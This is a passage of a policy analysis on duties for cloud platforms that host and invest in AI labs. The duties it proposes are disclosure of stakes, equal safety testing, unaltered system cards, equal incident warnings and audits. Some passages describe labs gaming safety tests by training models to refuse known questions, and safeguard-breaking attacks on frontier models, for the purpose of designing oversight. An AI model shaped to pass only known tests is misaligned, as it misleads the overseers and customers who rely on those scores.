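*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines ways to govern models once they are in use, including through marketplaces. Ansari rates twenty tools for monitoring, checking and enforcement, and finds that fifteen use technology already in commercial use. However, Ansari assumes in these ratings that the company running the model cooperates. A dishonest company could lie about which model it was running, so a safety duty that relied entirely on a platform's own reports would be weak.

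Smaller marketplaces have already had to judge other people's models. In 2022 a researcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful internet forum, to Hugging Face. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how the company, which had no policy for such a case, improvised. Its chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with more warnings and without the easy-to-use demo, but staff later blocked access altogether.

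Gorwa and Veale conclude that marketplaces cannot examine every model for every harm. They propose standard "evidence packs", which would tell people who report a dangerous model what information to supply. Amazon and Microsoft have much more money than Hugging Face, but Microsoft lists over 1,900 models, so a testing duty should cover frontier models and close competitors and leave out the many small, specialised ones.

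### Whether competition already does the job

ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a paper on competition policy for AI products, warns against regulating too early. New AI companies keep entering the market and raising money, and OpenAI and Anthropic grew large despite competing with much richer companies. Regulators who act now might guess wrong about who will have power in five years and discourage useful experiments.

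Stucke and Ezrachi answer in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that competition authorities made the opposite mistake with search engines and social networks, acting only after a few companies were entrenched. They argue that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it.

There is also less evidence of harm than some advocates suggest. Ramzanali and Rajan write that the FTC found a cloud company putting a startup behind a partner lab in the queue for chips, but the evidence in the published study does not go that far.

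ICLE's argument is strongest on price, because customers can buy Claude from three platforms or from Anthropic and compare prices. They can't compare safety so easily, and competition does little to improve what buyers can't see. Amazon and Microsoft compete hard for the same customers, yet none of the six catalogue pages compared earlier gave a safety test result. Neither company gains much by pointing out that the other omits these results for Claude or GPT, since both own shares in the labs that make those models.

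### Six duties

The table adapts these proposals to safety information. "Comparable models" means frontier models and others sold for similar uses.

| Duty | Who would do what | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose stakes | The platform states on each catalogue page what it owns of the lab and whether it shares the lab's revenue | Anyone compares the page with company filings |
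| Apply published tests to all comparable models | The platform publishes its tests and pass marks in advance, runs the tests on its own models and everyone else's, and publishes the scores | Scores are missing, or outsiders repeat the tests and get different results |
| Pass on the lab's safety information unaltered | The lab supplies a current system card; the platform links to it and lists any differences in its own copy of the model | Anyone compares the page with the lab's website |
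| Give equal notice of incidents | The platform warns labs and customers by the same deadlines, whoever made the model | An auditor compares the dates of the warnings |
| Keep safety staff and rivals' secrets apart from sales and model teams | The platform restricts who can see unpublished findings and what they may do with them | Access records or a whistleblower reveal it |
| Allow outside audit | An independent auditor checks the other five duties every year and publishes the results | The regulator repeats some of the auditor's checks |

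### Does disclosing a stake help?

Stock analysts already work under a similar disclosure rule. FINRA, which regulates American brokers, requires a research report to disclose when the broker's firm owns 1% or more of a class of shares in the company under review. Brookings also discloses, below Ramzanali and Wheeler's article, that Google is one of its donors. Amazon could put one sentence on Claude's page: "Amazon owns shares in Anthropic, the company that makes this model."

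Experiments suggest that such a disclosure may not protect the reader and can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to guess how much money was in a jar of coins. The volunteers saw the jar briefly and from a distance, and advisers who had looked more closely suggested a figure. Advisers who earned more when the volunteers guessed accurately suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the volunteers guessed high suggested about $20, or about $24 if the volunteers knew about that incentive.

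The volunteers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than those who didn't know. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. They may also have felt that a fair warning entitled them to exaggerate.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure fell when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. An insurer's developer reading a disclosure alone on a web page should therefore feel little pressure, though a customer on a call with an AWS account manager might feel more.

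A third experiment was more encouraging. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest were more likely to avoid one if they would have to disclose it. But Amazon is very unlikely to sell Anthropic shares worth tens of billions of dollars to avoid a one-sentence disclosure on a web page.

These experiments involved small sums and strangers, so they can't show how a company will choose its software. But the insurer would face the same problem as the volunteers. Even if it learns that Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, it won't know how far to discount Microsoft's praise for a GPT model's "built-in safeguards". With scores for GPT, Claude and Grok on the same test, it could check that praise. Disclosure is a poor substitute for those scores and should accompany them.

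### Testing every comparable model the same way

The closest precedent for equal tests is the regulation of airline booking systems. In the early 1980s, American travel agents booked flights through computer systems owned by airlines, which placed their own flights higher on the screen. In 1984, US regulators required the systems to rank flights by consistent criteria that ignored which airline operated them. Airlines could still own the systems and list their own flights. An equal-tests duty would similarly let Microsoft keep its stake in OpenAI and rank GPT models.

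A badly written equal-treatment law could force a platform to sell a dangerous model. Ramzanali's cloud bill has no explicit safety exception, so a rejected lab might sue the platform for discrimination and seek triple damages. The platform would argue that an unsafe lab is not "similarly situated" to a safe one, and a court would have to decide.

A duty to apply the same tests to its own and rivals' models avoids this problem, because a platform can reject any model that fails. Microsoft could still have held back Grok 4. Suppose the limit is compliance with 10% of harmful requests, a rival's model complies with 14%, and the platform's own model complies with 12%. The platform may reject the rival's model, but it must then withdraw its own. It will be tempted to raise the limit to 13%, which would pass its own model and still exclude the rival's, so it should have to publish the limit before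 it sees the scores.

A lab that knows a test's questions can game the test by training its model to refuse exactly those. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Measurements on the road exposed the difference.

A platform can publish its method and grading rules but keep some questions secret. If a model fails 1% of the published questions (3 of 300) but 12% of the secret ones (12 of 100), its lab should explain the difference. The platform must also keep the secret questions from its own model developers, who would otherwise have the best opportunity to cheat.

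**Attackers.** A published ranking would show criminals which model is easiest to misuse, but they can often find this out cheaply without it. FAR.AI, for example, broke the safeguards of two frontier models for less than $300 each. Honest customers have less reason to spend that money and may not know how to test the safeguards. The platform can publish how often attacks succeeded without publishing the prompts, and can briefly delay a result that would reveal a flaw the lab is about to fix.

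**Liability.** A company that tests a product and finds a defect is in a worse position in court than one that never tested it. EU law creates a similar problem for websites that host other people's content. Gorwa and Veale explain that a host is generally protected from liability until it has specific knowledge of something illegal and fails to act quickly. It is unclear what counts as knowledge when understanding the evidence takes scientific analysis. A service like Bedrock may not qualify for the protection, because AWS runs the models itself.

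This is a good argument against relying on voluntary tests. If the law requires every platform to test, none can gain an advantage by staying ignorant. Lawmakers could also limit how plaintiffs use results that a platform publishes promptly. US law already bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages, so that the board can investigate crashes without deciding who pays. A platform that found a defect and hid it should not get this protection.

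If labs had to pay for the tests, small ones might leave the platform. A full set of tests costing $100,000 would be 0.01% of revenue for a lab selling $1 billion a year through the platform, but 25% for a lab selling $400,000.

The platform, rather than the labs, should pay for testing. Testing 30 models would cost it $3 million a year, or 0.03% of $10 billion in model sales. It might recover the money by charging every lab slightly more, but that charge would rise with a lab's sales. A small lab would still bear some of the burden, because it would need staff to answer questions and fix whatever the tests found.

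### Passing on documents and warnings

Chemical distributors have a duty much like the one proposed for system cards. In the United States, the manufacturer writes a safety data sheet describing a chemical's hazards, and the distributor must give it to business customers with the first delivery. When the manufacturer updates the sheet, the distributor must send the new version with the next delivery. A platform could do the same with less effort, because it would only have to keep a link up to date.

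A platform can publish a lab's system card unaltered and still disagree with it. If the card reports a 2% attack success rate and the platform measures 9%, customers should see both figures and know who produced each one. The platform should also explain how its own copy of the model differs from the one the card describes, for example if it uses an older classifier or an extra safety prompt. Otherwise, even an exact copy of the card could mislead customers about the service they are buying.

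The best template for a rule on incidents may be the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Fair Disclosure, which stops companies from giving important news to favoured investors first. A company that deliberately tells an investor or analyst something that matters to its share price must tell the public at the same time. If it discloses the news by accident, it must publish it promptly. It may still share the news with people who have agreed to keep it confidential.

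A platform's engineers could work on a flaw in confidence with a lab, but once the platform warned one group of customers, it would have to warn all affected customers. Deadlines for these warnings could depend on the severity of the flaw and would be the same for every developer. A lab that was always warned late could then cite a missed deadline.

An evidence pack containing the model's version, the settings, the replies and the number of attempts would make it harder for the platform to dismiss an outside researcher's report of a flaw as too vague. An auditor could also use the packs to check whether the platform had demanded more evidence of flaws in its partner's models than in a rival's.

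### Separate teams and outside audits

American telephone companies have to connect one another's calls, so they have a duty to protect rivals' secrets. A company that gets private information from a competitor to provide service may use it only for that purpose, and not for its own marketing. Credit rating agencies likewise may not let anyone involved in sales or marketing help decide a rating. A cloud platform would need both rules. At Amazon, the first would keep Anthropic's secrets from the Nova team, and the second would keep the sales department from influencing its safety testers.

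Ramzanali's limit on using private cloud data covers some of this. Like the DMA's data rule, it would need an express exception that lets a platform repair its own model after finding the same flaw in a rival's. The duty should also apply to bonuses, because a safety tester who never meets a salesperson can still feel pressure if part of their pay depends on the platform's Claude sales.

One existing model for audits is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have recently sold the platform other services related to what it is auditing. These limits reduce the conflict of interest seen in credit ratings but don't remove it, because an auditor may still want the platform's business next year. The regulator could address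 this by choosing the auditor and billing the platform.

An auditor would need to see test results the platform chose not to publish, the dates of its warnings, and the record of who opened which files, but would not always need the model itself. Heim and colleagues describe confidential computing, which uses protected areas inside chips to prove selected facts about a program while keeping the rest secret. A lab might use it to prove a model's test score without sharing the weights. In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered the technique promising but not yet fully proven in everyday use.

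### Structural separation

All six duties leave the conflict of interest in place and are meant to control its effects. Structural separation would remove the conflict by barring platforms from owning labs or competing models. Ramzanali's sample bill would give cloud companies a year to comply and would also ban shared staff and directors.

The bill treats 25% of a company's stock as control, so Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, roughly 27% in October 2025, would be illegal. Smaller stakes would also be illegal if they came with competitively sensitive information or influence over strategy. Amazon might therefore be able to keep its non-voting shares in Anthropic, and still profit when Claude did well, if it gave up its inside information and any influence.

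Railroads once used a similar gap. In 1906 Congress barred them from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, mainly to stop them from favouring their own coal. In 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad could still carry coal from a mining company in which it only owned shares, although later rulings narrowed the exception. A law separating cloud platforms from AI developers would leave the same gap if it barred platforms from controlling developers but still let them share in the profits.

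Ramzanali's bill would bar a cloud company from owning a business that "sells or otherwise makes available" an AI model. Taken literally, that would force Amazon to give up Bedrock as well as Nova. An independent Bedrock could rent machines from several clouds and would have no models of its own to favour. But customers would lose some of the convenience of buying models together with storage and security, and the labs would lose investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars.

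Separation would be easier to enforce than the six duties. A regulator can see who owns a company more easily than it can judge whether a warning was late, and it wouldn't have to keep checking thousands of small decisions. Ramzanali adds that some investors expect the cloud businesses to be worth more on their own, in which case shareholders might not lose from a split.

Separating cloud platforms from AI labs would make the rules on stakes and on favouring the platform's own models largely unnecessary, but customers would still need better safety information. A platform with no shares in any lab would still lose its margin whenever an alarmed customer stopped buying, so it could still profit by playing down every model's risks. The duties to test models, pass on system cards and warn customers would therefore be just as useful as before.

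### When the platform's own lab has the worse model

Under the margins and valuations in the earlier incentive model, a platform that owns 15% of lab A and none of lab B would gain $1.05 in value from each dollar spent on A's model and $0.30 from each dollar spent on B's.

The platform sends each model 400 harmful requests. A's model complies with 48 and B's with 12, giving attack success rates of 12% and 3%. The standard error of the difference is about 1.8 percentage points, so the 9-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

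Today the platform could keep the results to itself. It could also average them with the results of four easy tests on which both models score 99%, and announce overall safety scores of 97% for A and 99% for B. Both numbers would be accurate, but the insurer would probably think the models were about equally safe.

Under the six duties, the safety team sends both labs their results on the same day, before the sales department sees them. Lab A replies that the platform is running an old version of its classifier. The team installs the current version and repeats the test. A's model now complies with 32 requests, or 8%, which is still clearly worse than B's result.

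The second test is fair only if B would have had the same chance. Suppose B's model had done badly a year earlier and the platform had published the score after two days, without a retest. An auditor comparing the two cases would find favouritism even though every published number was correct. The rules should therefore give every lab the same time to respond and the same number of retests.

The platform publishes 8% for A and 3% for B, with a note that it owns part of A. It links to A's system card, which reports 4%, and explains that A tested with an additional filter. It also tells existing customers that they had been running the model with an outdated classifier, within the same deadline that would apply to B's customers. The sales team learns the results when everyone else does. The insurer can now choose B, or A with the filter added.

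If the scores move $20 million of yearly sales from A to B, the platform loses $0.75 on each dollar, or $15 million. If an auditor has a 50% chance of discovering a hidden result, the fine must exceed $30 million for the platform to lose money, on average, by hiding it. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a false statement about catastrophic risk would be far too low to deter this.

The platform could also help lab A by replacing the test next year with one that A's model passes easily. An auditor who checks only whether the platform followed its own rules would approve the change. The platform should therefore have to run the old and new tests side by side for a year and publish both sets of scores, so that customers can see whether A's model improved or only the test changed.
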